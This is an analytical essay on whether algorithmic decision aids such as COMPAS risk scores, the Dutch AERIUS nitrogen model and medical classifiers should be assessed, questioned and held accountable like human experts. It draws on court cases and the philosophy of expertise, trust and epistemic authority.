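# Should algorithmic decision aids be assessed and challenged like human experts?

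## Decision aids, human experts and the claim that they should be treated alike

A decision aid is a system whose output informs a decision that a person or public body formally makes. A judge might read a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending before passing sentence, a provincial authority might read a forecast of a project's pollution before granting or refusing a permit, and a doctor might read a suggested diagnosis before treating a patient. Each could have put much the same question to a human expert. Societies have long licensed human experts, made them disclose how they work, questioned them, and punished them when they fail badly. Lawyers, philosophers and doctors disagree about how far those practices should extend to software, and much of the disagreement comes from treating several different questions as one.

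### What counts as a decision aid

A person has to act on a decision aid's output before it takes effect. If a benefits system stops a payment as soon as recorded income passes a limit, without an official looking at the case, the decision is automated.

The line between aiding a decision and making it is less firm than it sounds. Under the Dutch nitrogen programme that began in July 2015, provinces decided on permits with the help of AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature. According to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, nobody assessed the extra deposition when granting a permit if it stayed below the site's threshold (0.05 or 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year), because the programme had already set room aside for it. An official still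 signed the permit, but the calculated deposition had determined whether anyone assessed it. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, therefore calls this partly automated decision-making.

A decision aid also differs from a measuring device. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) groups camera images, thermometer readings and the opinions of expert systems together as information that machines convey. A thermometer registers a state that exists now, and anyone with a second thermometer can check it. Nobody can check AERIUS's output this way when a decision is made. The Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl justifies the use of models on the ground that nobody can measure the effect of future activities. Nor can anyone measure a crime that a defendant may commit in two years' time. Diagnosis is closer to measurement because the disease is already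 present, though it may take a biopsy or some weeks to show.

Some devices resemble both instruments and experts. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, give the example of a home digital assistant. It records sound, time and position as an instrument does, but it also infers from a voice who was speaking and in what tone, which is closer to what an expert does.

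### Three examples

The sentencing example is the case of Eric Loomis. According to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges. More serious counts were dropped, but the judge could still consider them as background for the sentence. The presentence report, which gives a judge the offender's history, included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. The judge cited the scores among other factors and refused probation. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, describes such tools as equations that turn an offender's criminal record and biographical and psychological information into a score, which is used to assign the offender a level of risk. The Harvard Law Review's comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) calls them increasingly common in presentence reports.

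Loomis argued that the use of the risk score at his sentencing violated due process, in part because the tool was proprietary. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the challenge but attached conditions, which Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* lists. Judges must receive the scores with a notice that the tool is proprietary, that it lacks validation in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately classifies black offenders as higher risk. A score may bear on diversion programmes and the terms of probation, but it may not justify a longer or shorter sentence. Abrahamson's concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* added that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The vendor equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* stresses that the score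 was not determinative, since other independent factors supported the decision. A decision aid is supposed to work this way, but it is harder to know whether it did in the judge's mind.

AERIUS is the planning example. RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, maintains it, and public authorities and people who want to build or farm use its calculations for permits. A user enters an activity, such as a housing estate with its machinery and traffic. The software applies emission factors, which RIVM describes as figures for how much nitrogen a vehicle emits per kilometre or a farm animal emits in a given type of housing. Dispersion models then estimate how much nitrogen lands on each sensitive site. RIVM updates the data every year, which can change the results. From the 2021 edition, for instance, RIVM cut off the calculation at 25 km from the source. After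 the 2022 edition came out, according to the National Law Review, applicants still waiting for a decision had to calculate again, even if the old version had shown no increase.

Many permit applications depended on these numbers. The Raad van State counted 4,299 between July 2015 and the end of 2016, for housing, roads, industry and livestock. The case before it concerned six farms near two peat bogs. For one of them, with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, the file gave a maximum increase of 2.99 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year on the nearest bog. This figure was a forecast, though its two decimals make it look like a measurement. The local conservation group that appealed complained that interested parties could find out very little about the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind it.

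*Artificial Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019) describes an older and a newer form of medical decision aid. In the older form, a doctor enters patient data into a program that compares them with a threshold from published clinical guidelines and recommends intervention if the patient crosses it. The doctor can look up the guideline and disagree. In the newer form, a machine-learning system finds its own patterns in large collections of past cases. Haupt's examples include Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, and systems that read medical images. A doctor using the newer form may pass on a result without understanding how the system produced it.

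### How societies handle human experts

Human experts face four kinds of control. The first is selection, as they train, sit examinations, obtain a licence and build up a record. The second is disclosure, as they must tell clients or courts how they reached a view and whether they have an interest in the outcome. Third, patients, colleagues or opposing counsel can question them. Fourth, if their advice was bad enough, they face sanctions, from damages to the loss of their licence. Some of these controls applied in the nitrogen case, where the Raad van State obtained a report from a foundation that advises administrative courts on environmental and planning matters, let both sides comment on it, and heard four of the foundation's experts at the hearing.

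Haupt's account of professional advice explains why the controls exist. A doctor's advice is useful because the doctor knows things the patient does not, but this also means that the patient, without medical training, is badly placed to tell good advice from bad. The law therefore protects patients where they cannot judge the advice themselves. Licensing applies before anyone gives advice and signals that the adviser is likely to be reliable. Fiduciary duties, which bind a person in whom someone else has placed trust, require care and loyalty while the relationship lasts. Informed consent requires the doctor to tell the patient what the patient needs to know to make a decision. Malpractice liability and professional discipline apply afterwards, and malpractice is judged by what the profession itself accepts. Haupt points out that this liability is unusual in American law, because freedom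 of speech protects most people who say false things but is no defence for a professional who gives bad advice.

Haupt then considers software. She assumes that for now the doctor remains the professional, so a human being still holds the licence and bears the liability. But she also recognises that the main gap in knowledge may come to be between the software and the client, and that a licensed doctor who knows nothing about the technology is a poor supervisor of it. She concludes that the existing rules should stay wherever they still protect the patient, and that new ones should be written where the software falls outside them. She finds the hardest case to be a machine-learning system that advises patients directly.

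Her argument probably applies more strongly in court than in the clinic. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis has at least studied the disease, but a judge who reads a risk score has usually had no training in risk statistics and is in roughly the same position as Haupt's patient. One part of the account does not transfer, because a doctor owes loyalty to the patient whom the advice concerns. COMPAS scores go to a judge and AERIUS forecasts to an authority, while the defendant or the neighbouring conservation group is a third party who never asked for them. The closer human counterpart in those two cases is an expert who reports to a court, owes duties to it and expects hostile questions.

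### Opacity, calibration, validation and error

An algorithm is opaque when its user cannot trace how it produced an output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, as when a vendor treats the weights in a risk score as a trade secret. Another is lack of training. A farmer's neighbour, for example, could have every formula in a dispersion model and still be unable to follow it. The third is the way machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Haupt quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that if engineers refit the same neural network to the same data from different random starting values, its intermediate layers will contain different features. Even the engineers therefore have no single list of reasons to give.

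Different causes of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired specialist can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps much with a network that has thousands of interacting features. Human experts are opaque too, mostly because their listeners lack training.

A risk score is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 defendants a 30% chance of reoffending. If about 300 reoffend, the score is well calibrated at that level; if only 150 do, it overstates the risk. Good calibration is not enough to make a score useful. A tool that gave every defendant the average reoffending rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a judge distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

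Validation means testing a system on cases that its makers did not use to build it, ideally with independent testers and in the setting where people will use it. Grimm and colleagues compare reusing the same cases to giving students a college examination whose questions they have already seen. They show why the setting matters with an automatic transcript of a voicemail from Cormack's bank. It had about 100 of 120 words right, or 83%, which was enough to convey the message, but the same error rate in the digits of a telephone number would have made the number useless. The setting was also a problem for COMPAS, because Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study when Loomis was sentenced. For AERIUS, the conservation group pointed to an unexplained difference between measured and calculated concentrations of ammonia in the air.

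A false positive is an alarm about something that does not happen or is not there, and a false negative is a missed case. Suppose that 300 of another 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and a tool labels 350 of the 1,000 as high risk. If 200 of those 350 reoffend, the tool has produced 150 false positives and 100 false negatives. It has wrongly flagged about 21% of the defendants who do not reoffend and missed a third of those who do. A defendant may lose the chance of probation because of a false positive, whereas a false negative harms a future victim. In sepsis, a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment and a missed case may lead to death. Changing the threshold for an alarm reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

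### The parity claim and its rivals

The parity claim is that institutions should assess a decision aid, question it and hold it to account by the standards they apply to a human expert in the same role. Same assessment means that evidence of competence that is enough for a human expert is also enough for a decision aid, and that the same failings disqualify both. Same questioning means that a person affected by an output can probe it as far as they could probe an expert's opinion. Same accountability means that someone answers for bad advice as fully as the expert would have.

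A decision aid can be treated like a human expert in one of these ways but not the others. A state could test COMPAS against probation officers on the same defendants, which would satisfy same assessment, even if the vendor still refused to disclose the weights. RIVM's staff could explain every step of AERIUS in court, but nobody would lose a licence over a bad forecast. A hospital could accept full liability for a diagnostic system that no one can question.

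Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, gives the clearest argument for something like parity, although her subject is mainly opacity. Ross thinks machines are better compared with specialists than with ordinary people, the comparison earlier writers had made. We expect ordinary people to explain themselves in terms most others can follow, but patients can reasonably rely on a specialist whose reasoning they cannot follow, because licensing and board certification have verified the specialist's competence. Ross sees no special reason to forbid opaque software in high-stakes work if similar institutions could verify it.

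She then attaches three conditions: that neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the intended scale, that transparent models cannot practically do it, and that nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available. Ross accepts that many systems already in use may not meet them. Even under this version of parity, machines face a stricter standard in one respect, because the condition about transparent models goes beyond anything patients ask of doctors. For example, nobody bars a good surgeon from operating because an equally good one explains things better.

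The phrase "in the same role" is also difficult to apply, because the human expert who serves as the benchmark may not stay the same once the decision aid is introduced. Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), in *‘Is your accuser me, or is it the software?’*, used interviews and court hearing records to study a forensic laboratory that had introduced software for DNA profiling. The software was meant to support the analysts' decisions, but in practice it unsettled their authority.

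Ross reports that Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there is a double standard and defend holding machines to the stricter one. She also discusses Robbins, who would keep opaque systems out of morally sensitive decisions because no one can rule out that the systems rely on improper grounds. This concern is reasonable, since removing race from the data does not remove its influence on the result if postcode and university together stand in for it. A skewed score also has a wider effect than a prejudiced probation officer, because it affects every court that uses it rather than a single caseload.

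The case for holding algorithms to laxer standards starts from human failings. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* satirically applies the usual demands on algorithms to human decision-makers. It argues that human minds are black boxes and that techniques for reducing their biases have had limited success at scale, so institutions should hold off using people until they can be audited as regularly as algorithms are. The argument is serious, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If auditing is what makes software trustworthy, then software may require less explanation than human decisions do, but it requires far more testing.

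That is already an argument for the remaining rival view, that experts and decision aids should be held to different standards. Coyne (2025), in *Experts versus algorithms*, argues that experts do more than outperform a procedure on a narrow task. They also explain, justify, listen and revise, within institutions that expect it of them. If he is right, an accuracy test measures only part of what a court or patient gets from an expert, and passing it would not entitle software to the same treatment. Grimm and colleagues ask whether developers should have to disclose their test protocols and results, as makers of drugs and medical devices do. Surgeons face no such requirement, though unlike drugs they can be cross-examined.

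## Whether a decision aid counts as an expert or an instrument

How institutions should treat a decision aid depends partly on whether it is more like an instrument or an expert. If it resembles a thermometer, a court mainly needs to know whether someone calibrated it properly, whereas the court may also expect reasons and answers to follow-up questions if the aid resembles a specialist.

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people trust calculators and measuring instruments based on their design, their calibration and experience with them, without treating them as authorities. Many people do, rightly or wrongly, treat generative AI tools as authorities for jobs such as summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications.

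### The analogy and its premises

The usual argument for trusting some decision aids as people trust experts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A layperson can reasonably trust an expert whose reasoning the layperson cannot follow.
2. Some decision aids are at least as reliable as experts on the questions they handle.
3. Those decision aids are no more opaque to the layperson than the expert is.
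4. Therefore the layperson can reasonably trust them in the same way.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing else about experts matters to the trust people give them. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Bell (2026) adapts Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogy to show what such an argument requires. The expert and the system must share observable features, those features must be what makes trust in the expert appropriate, and no known difference between the two may break that connection. Bell finds counterparts in software for an expert's track record, competence in a field and opacity, but not for sincerity or a personal stake in the consequences. Bell thinks these last two rarely affect whether a source is likely to be right. On this approach, people reason about the system as if it were a human witness on a particular question, without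 claiming that it is one.

The premise about experts is true, but the trust it describes has conditions. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes these conditions among scientists. Members of a research team often lack the training to check each other's contributions, so they have to trust one another. But they review each other's work and document it so that other specialists can check it later. A patient who trusts a cardiologist benefits from similar arrangements, mostly without seeing them, and that trust would be much harder to defend if the arrangements didn't exist.

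Reliability is a factual matter that has to be settled for each system and task, and a high test score is weaker evidence of it than it may seem. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) discusses deep learning, in which engineers train a network of many layers on examples and usually test it on cases drawn from the same source. Networks that score equally well on that test can behave differently in use, and because they are opaque, engineers struggle to tell which will stay accurate. The test can also miss rare cases. Suppose that 500 rare conditions each appear in one scan out of 20,000. Together they account for 2.5% of scans, yet a test on 10,000 scans would probably include no example of about 300 of them. Duede concludes that past accuracy alone cannot justify belief in such a system's reliability. That may be too strict for a hospital that has checked a system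 against its own patients for years, but it is a fair objection to a vendor who offers one test result from somewhere else.

The premise about opacity often holds for laypeople but not for the specialists who are supposed to protect them. A patient cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but a second cardiologist can read the same scan and notes and point out a mistake. Even the engineers cannot check a large neural network this way. Koskinen accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent to themselves either, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large because second opinions are one of the main ways professions catch errors. A published checklist, however, is easier to follow than any cardiologist's reasoning.

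### Boisseau's objection and the reply

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Boisseau (2026) disputes all arguments that model a layperson's trust in an AI system on trust in a human expert. She particularly rejects an inference made by defenders of the analogy, who note that experts and AI systems are both opaque to some degree, call both black boxes, and conclude that non-experts may trust both blindly.

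She has also questioned the vocabulary that makes the analogy look natural. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she complains that people unscrupulously present high-performing systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". In an earlier chapter, *The Metonymical Trap* (2024), she asks whether such phrases are literal or metonymic, as when "the White House" stands for the officials who work there. If software literally issues diagnoses, it is already doing a doctor's job, and comparing it with a doctor seems obvious. But the comparison needs an argument if the phrase is shorthand for a doctor diagnosing with the help of a statistical pattern.

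Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. Its defenders aim to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and it could be such a source without being an expert. Given this aim, Majszak and Sartori judge her objections unsuccessful. They also question the choice between the two labels, since they regard AI as a new kind of case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

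Separating authority from expertise is sensible. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* likewise holds that the two do not cover the same cases, and that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A judge does this when she works through an engineer's calculation and finds it convincing. People also already use human experts as instruments, as when a food company averages the scores of trained tasters.

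The clarification answers the complaint that software lacks something an expert must have, such as beliefs. It does less to justify the step from opacity to trust, because that step concerns the grounds for trusting a source, whatever one calls it. If "authority" means only that the source is right more often than the layperson, then evidence of reliability is enough and the comparison of black boxes adds nothing. If "trust" means what a patient gives a doctor, the analogy needs equivalents of the second opinion and the medical board. Boisseau's objection is strong against blind trust but much weaker against trust in a system that independent specialists have tested.

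### Three accounts of expertise and authority

By the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's definition, an expert knows far more about a field than most people and can successfully apply that knowledge to new questions in the field. *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?*, a 2024 SOPhiA conference abstract, applies this definition to large language models, the systems behind conversational AI. It calls their status as experts complicated, partly because of the requirement about new questions.

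That requirement excludes many decision aids. COMPAS scores a new defendant every time, but it always answers the same few questions. A probation officer can consider a new question from a judge, such as whether a job offer in another town would lower the defendant's risk. A conversational model can also produce an answer, and one can test whether its answers to unfamiliar questions are good. It is harder to test whether the model has knowledge in the full sense, since philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief. Bell presumes that current systems have no real mental states, but acknowledges that some philosophers are more optimistic.

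Authority is easier to attain than expertise because it is relative to a person. Sepsis Watch could be an authority on sepsis for a newly qualified doctor and not for a specialist in intensive care. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability and their superiority to the user. (Whether their outputs should then replace the user's own reasons is a separate question.)

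Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, on which a thing is an authority because of the role it plays for the people who consult it. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), he reasons that AI systems and their users show the same asymmetries of knowledge, opacity and deference as human authorities and laypeople. Bell presents the account as a response to a dilemma. The conventional definition requires an authority to have superior knowledge and pass on information through testimony, which seems to rule out anything without intentions and beliefs, yet people defer to such things in much the way they defer to human authorities. Hauswald therefore redefines an authority as a source for which certain facts about it indicate the truth so strongly that a person should adopt the view those facts point to.

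Bell objects that this definition covers too much. Tree rings indicate a tree's age strongly enough for anyone to accept the count, so the tree would count as an authority on its own age. The objection succeeds against the definition as Bell states it, and a thermometer raises the same problem. A defender could add that an authority must handle a range of questions, but that would bring the account closer to Goldman's and exclude COMPAS again. The broad definition may do little harm in court, as long as nobody infers from the word "authority" that people should do more than believe the source's outputs.

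Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), by contrast, argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems are not experts, however accurate they are. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through the intellectual abilities of the person who has them. On this view, expertise requires understanding, and AI systems neither stand in the right relation to understanding nor display the required abilities. *New Publication*, a notice about the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, adds that AI can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

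Ferrario and colleagues do allow that a human and a system working together can have expertise. They draw on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. They argue that when a person successfully appropriates a system, a hybrid agent emerges that can be both an expert and an authority, and that discussions of trust should concern this hybrid. An experienced doctor who knows which patients tend to trigger false alarms in Sepsis Watch might form such a hybrid with it, but a judge who reads a COMPAS score in a presentence report almost certainly does not. The difference is the person's skill in using the output.

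The hybrid account probably describes good medical practice better than the claim that the software is an expert. Its weak point is the condition that the software be "successfully" appropriated. A doctor can know a great deal about sepsis, and about how the system usually behaves, without knowing how the network produced a particular alarm. If successful appropriation requires that knowledge, deep learning will rarely qualify, and if it doesn't, the human understands only part of what the hybrid does.

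### Why deep learning fits neither category

Duede starts instead with instruments, and asks what justifies scientists in relying on them. He uses the term broadly, to include regression and computer simulation, and divides instruments into two groups.

Physical instruments work through a causal process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron in a gas-filled tube, that electron frees others in an electric field, and the device registers the resulting charge. Users do not have to know the theory. People tested substances with litmus for centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate account of refraction. Once users have established the conditions under which such an instrument works, they can rely on the physical process under those conditions.

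Simulations and statistical methods carry out a procedure that people have designed. Users are justified in relying on that procedure if they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. In theory, someone with enough patience could do the calculation by hand. AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen software, fits this description well. Its dispersion models and emission factors may be wrong, but specialists can dispute them on stated grounds, as they can limits such as the 25 km cut-off.

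Duede denies that deep learning belongs in either group. He argues that although a model runs on physical hardware, no causal process ties its output to the world in the way that heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. A patient's body does cause the image on an X-ray detector, but Duede is concerned with the later step, in which a learned function turns the pixels into a classification. Engineers know the arithmetic of that function exactly, but they do not know which general principles it applies, or whether it applies any that a person could state. Duede observed in 2022 that the available methods for explaining networks showed how a model responds to particular inputs but did not reveal general rules. This part of his argument weakens to the extent that newer methods can recover such rules.

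Deep learning does not fit the category of experts either. Duede holds that an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for what she claims, and that users relate differently to a network's processing than to an expert's reasoning. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers need a new account of what justifies it.

Deep learning models may be more like physical instruments than Duede suggests. A mercury thermometer fails below about −39°C, where mercury freezes, but a user who knows this can rely on it above that temperature. A hospital could similarly restrict an image classifier to adults and one type of scanner, and retest it every few months. These limits are less secure, though, because no physical law guarantees that the classifier will perform as well on next year's patients as it did on last year's.

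### Trust and reliance

Koskinen's argument depends on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A climber may feel betrayed when a rope breaks, but the rope had no obligation to hold. Trust of this moral kind is appropriate only towards those whom others can hold responsible for their actions.

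Koskinen defends the view that science needs this kind of trust because no member of a large team can vouch for the whole result. Researchers have to assume that their colleagues did not invent data or work carelessly, and that they made acceptable trade-offs between risks. Instruments have so far caused little difficulty, because a researcher may rely on one she does not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement because its computations are too fast and complex for anyone to fully understand how it reaches its results.

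Koskinen considers several solutions. Philosophers could ask only whether the systems are reliable, but that would ignore the arguments that trust is necessary. They could treat the systems as partial members of the team, but such members could not bear responsibility. Or they could say that a person and a system together form an extended agent, with the person responsible for both. This resembles the hybrid of Ferrario and colleagues, but Koskinen sees a difficulty in making a person responsible for a system that is opaque to them.

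Peters (2024) disagrees with Koskinen in *Living with Uncertainty*. He thinks people can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of opaque systems, and accuses Koskinen of overlooking similarities between human and AI opacity. His objection has some merit. The head of a clinic can't see into a junior doctor's mind, but she takes responsibility for the doctor's diagnoses by checking the work and limiting what the doctor may do alone.

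*Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample from practice in AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Scientists rely on it although nobody can follow its inner workings. The article argues that this is acceptable because what they need is reliability, established by testing for the context in question. Trust is still necessary, but the researchers who test the system are the ones who must earn it, and they do not need to understand every step inside it.

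Treating a decision aid as an instrument, to be relied on when trusted people have tested it, seems the better model, and it is demanding enough. COMPAS had not been validated in Wisconsin, so the judge in Loomis's case could not point to a trusted tester who had checked it on the state's offenders. Although the score could have been wrong, it could not have betrayed the court, as the vendor could have by concealing bad results.

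Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron's view that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Koskinen could accept much of this as justified reliance, but she could not accept that a good record means there is someone to blame when the system fails.

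### Four cases

A thermometer is an instrument on every account here except Hauswald's definition, as Bell reports it. A thermometer produces one kind of output, without reasons. A hospital that relies on one needs to know the range in which it works and who last checked it.

A risk checklist might give a defendant one point for being under 25, one for each earlier conviction and one for being unemployed. A judge could add up the points by hand. The checklist is an instrument in Duede's broad sense because it applies a statistical association found in past cases. Using it assumes that the association also holds for the people being scored, so a checklist that hasn't been validated locally falls short even as an instrument. Keeping the weights secret makes the checklist harder to check, but it is still an instrument.

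An image classifier that marks possible tumours is harder to place in either category. A biopsy can often show whether its output was right, and Duede grants that opacity does not matter where people can verify the output independently. Much depends on how the hospital uses the classifier. If the hospital uses it only to set the order in which a radiologist reads scans, the radiologist will still look at all of them. If no one looks at a scan after a negative output, the hospital is treating that output as a claim about the patient and needs evidence to support it.

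A conversational model comes closest to the expert's role because a doctor can ask it why it suggested a diagnosis, add a symptom and ask again. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that plausible language can replace evaluation, so that the user gets an answer without exercising judgment. The article attributes this to generative systems' inability to verify claims or maintain beliefs. The criticism applies less well to a model that looks up documents or runs calculations before it answers, since the user can inspect the documents and calculations. Bell mentions another weakness, sycophancy, which is language models' tendency to agree with the user. An expert witness who kept agreeing with counsel under pressure would soon lose the court's confidence, even if the answers were fluent.

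*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) sets three requirements for AI agents that people use as sources of knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Competence can also be required of an instrument such as a thermometer. Requiring virtuous behaviour makes sense only for something that can respond to a challenge well or badly, so it can apply to a conversational model but not to a checklist.

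### Where the label affects the parity claim

A state should want to know the error rates of both COMPAS and its probation officers, whether COMPAS counts as an expert or an instrument. But treating them alike would also mean requiring the same evidence of competence from both, and here the distinction matters. Medical training gives some assurance about cases that no examiner tested, because the doctor learned reasons that apply to them. For a classifier, that assurance has to come from more testing or tighter limits on its use.

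How a court can question a decision aid depends on what the aid can do. The court can examine a checklist by reading its items and asking a statistician about the weights. A checklist or an image classifier cannot defend its output, so a person has to. A conversational model can answer questions about its output, but calling it an expert would not show that those answers explain how it reached that output.

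Whether a decision aid is called an expert or an instrument matters little for accountability. If Koskinen is right about responsibility, nobody can hold the aid itself to account, whatever it is called. A legislature can still require a developer, a tester or a hospital to answer for bad advice as fully as a human expert would. Calling the software an expert would not help with that, and it might make it easier for those people to blame the software.

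## When a decision-maker is justified in deferring

A judge who relies on a risk score she cannot check is deferring to it, much as a patient defers to a surgeon. The judge gives the score special weight because of its source, beyond any reasons that come with it. This raises an old difficulty, which appears in Plato's *Charmides* when Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

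A novice usually lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that the novice can have separate reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. He disagrees with the philosopher John Hardwig, who concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice who hears two experts contradict each other: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He wrote about people, but a judge or doctor can look for the same evidence about software.

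### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Arguments can help a novice decide which expert to trust in two ways. He may understand the premises and see that they support the conclusion, but this is rare, because much of an expert's argument rests on claims that only other experts can judge. He can also watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never answers hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since lawyers coach witnesses to give them.

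A COMPAS score comes with no argument. A vendor's statistician and a defence statistician can argue about it, and the judge may learn which of them knows more about the tool. A conversational model does produce arguments, but arguing well is much weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a human witness. When a witness answers hard questions fluently, one likely explanation is that they know the subject. Developers train language models to write fluently about almost anything, so we should expect a fluent answer whether or not it is right.

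Goldman's treatment of agreement is probably the most useful part of his account for software. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, they add nothing to the guru's word. In general, if a first source has said that a claim H is true, the value of a second source's agreement depends on this ratio:

P(second source agrees | first source says H, and H is true) ÷ P(second source agrees | first source says H, and H is false)

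If the second source is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". This can be true even of a source that agrees with the first in only 40% of cases.

Suppose one in ten of a hospital's scans shows a tumour, and an image classifier flags 90% of the scans with a tumour and 10% of those without. If it flags a scan, the chance of a tumour is 50%. If a second classifier is equally accurate, makes its errors independently and also flags the scan, the chance rises to 90%. But suppose both classifiers were trained on the same archive, in which radiologists had mislabelled a certain kind of scar as a tumour. Both will then tend to flag that scar. If the second classifier repeats 96% of the first one's correct flags and 60% of its false ones,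 its agreement raises the chance of a tumour from 50% to only about 62%. Buying the classifiers from different companies would not help if both companies had used that archive.

Human specialists also share textbooks and teachers, and Goldman thinks such interdependence is widespread. A second specialist's agreement adds support if she worked from separate evidence, or if she examined the first one's reasoning critically and could have rejected it. A hospital can measure the overlap between two classifiers directly, which is rarely practical with two surgeons. It can run both classifiers on old scans with known diagnoses and count how often the second repeats the first one's mistakes.

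Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings as another form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Nobody can examine a neural network's grasp of method in this way, so a certificate for one is mostly a report of test results, and it covers only the version tested. A doctor changes slowly after qualifying, but a yearly update of AERIUS can change the result for the same farm overnight.

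To show how far interests can distort expert opinion, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A judge has as much reason to ask about the interests of a risk tool's vendor as about those of an expert witness. Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI systems, and the tool itself earns no fee, but someone, often the seller, chose the training data and decided which validation results to publish. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect than a fee, because the other experts he might consult have the same bias.

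Conversational models can also mislead in ways that resemble an adviser's bias. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, argues that an expert adviser must be knowledgeable and truthful but need not care about the person they advise. A language model has no motives, so he replaces truthfulness with three requirements on its behaviour. The model must not nudge users towards a course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks. A hospital could test the second requirement by giving the model the same medical question twice, with opposite hints about which answer the user hopes for.

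Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Checking the expert's past answers seems to require knowledge the novice lacks, but Goldman replies that answers only experts can give today may be plain to anyone later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

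Goldman admits that a juror cannot go out and collect an expert witness's track record. Software's record should be easier to collect, because testers can run the software on thousands of old cases, but they still need to know the right answers. Police records show whether a released defendant was arrested again, but nobody can see whether an imprisoned defendant would have reoffended if released. Similarly, after a farm expands, instruments near a peat bog measure nitrogen from every source in the area, so they cannot directly confirm AERIUS's figure for that farm. Confidence in AERIUS therefore has to rest more on the arguments for its formulas and on independent specialists' assessments of them.

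Using this evidence well also takes some expertise. A judge who reads a validation study has to notice whether the testers reused the cases used to build the tool, and a doctor has to tell a serious certifying body from a trade association. It makes more sense for a court system or health authority to do this work once than for every judge and doctor to attempt it alone.

### Preemption and the track-record argument

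A decision-maker who has good grounds for thinking a source more reliable than she is must still decide what to do with her own opinion. Defenders of preemption think she should set it aside. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell people what to do. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator are supposed to act on the arbitrator's decision without reopening the arguments it was meant to settle. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. Lange formulates, but rejects, a version for AI in which the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim.

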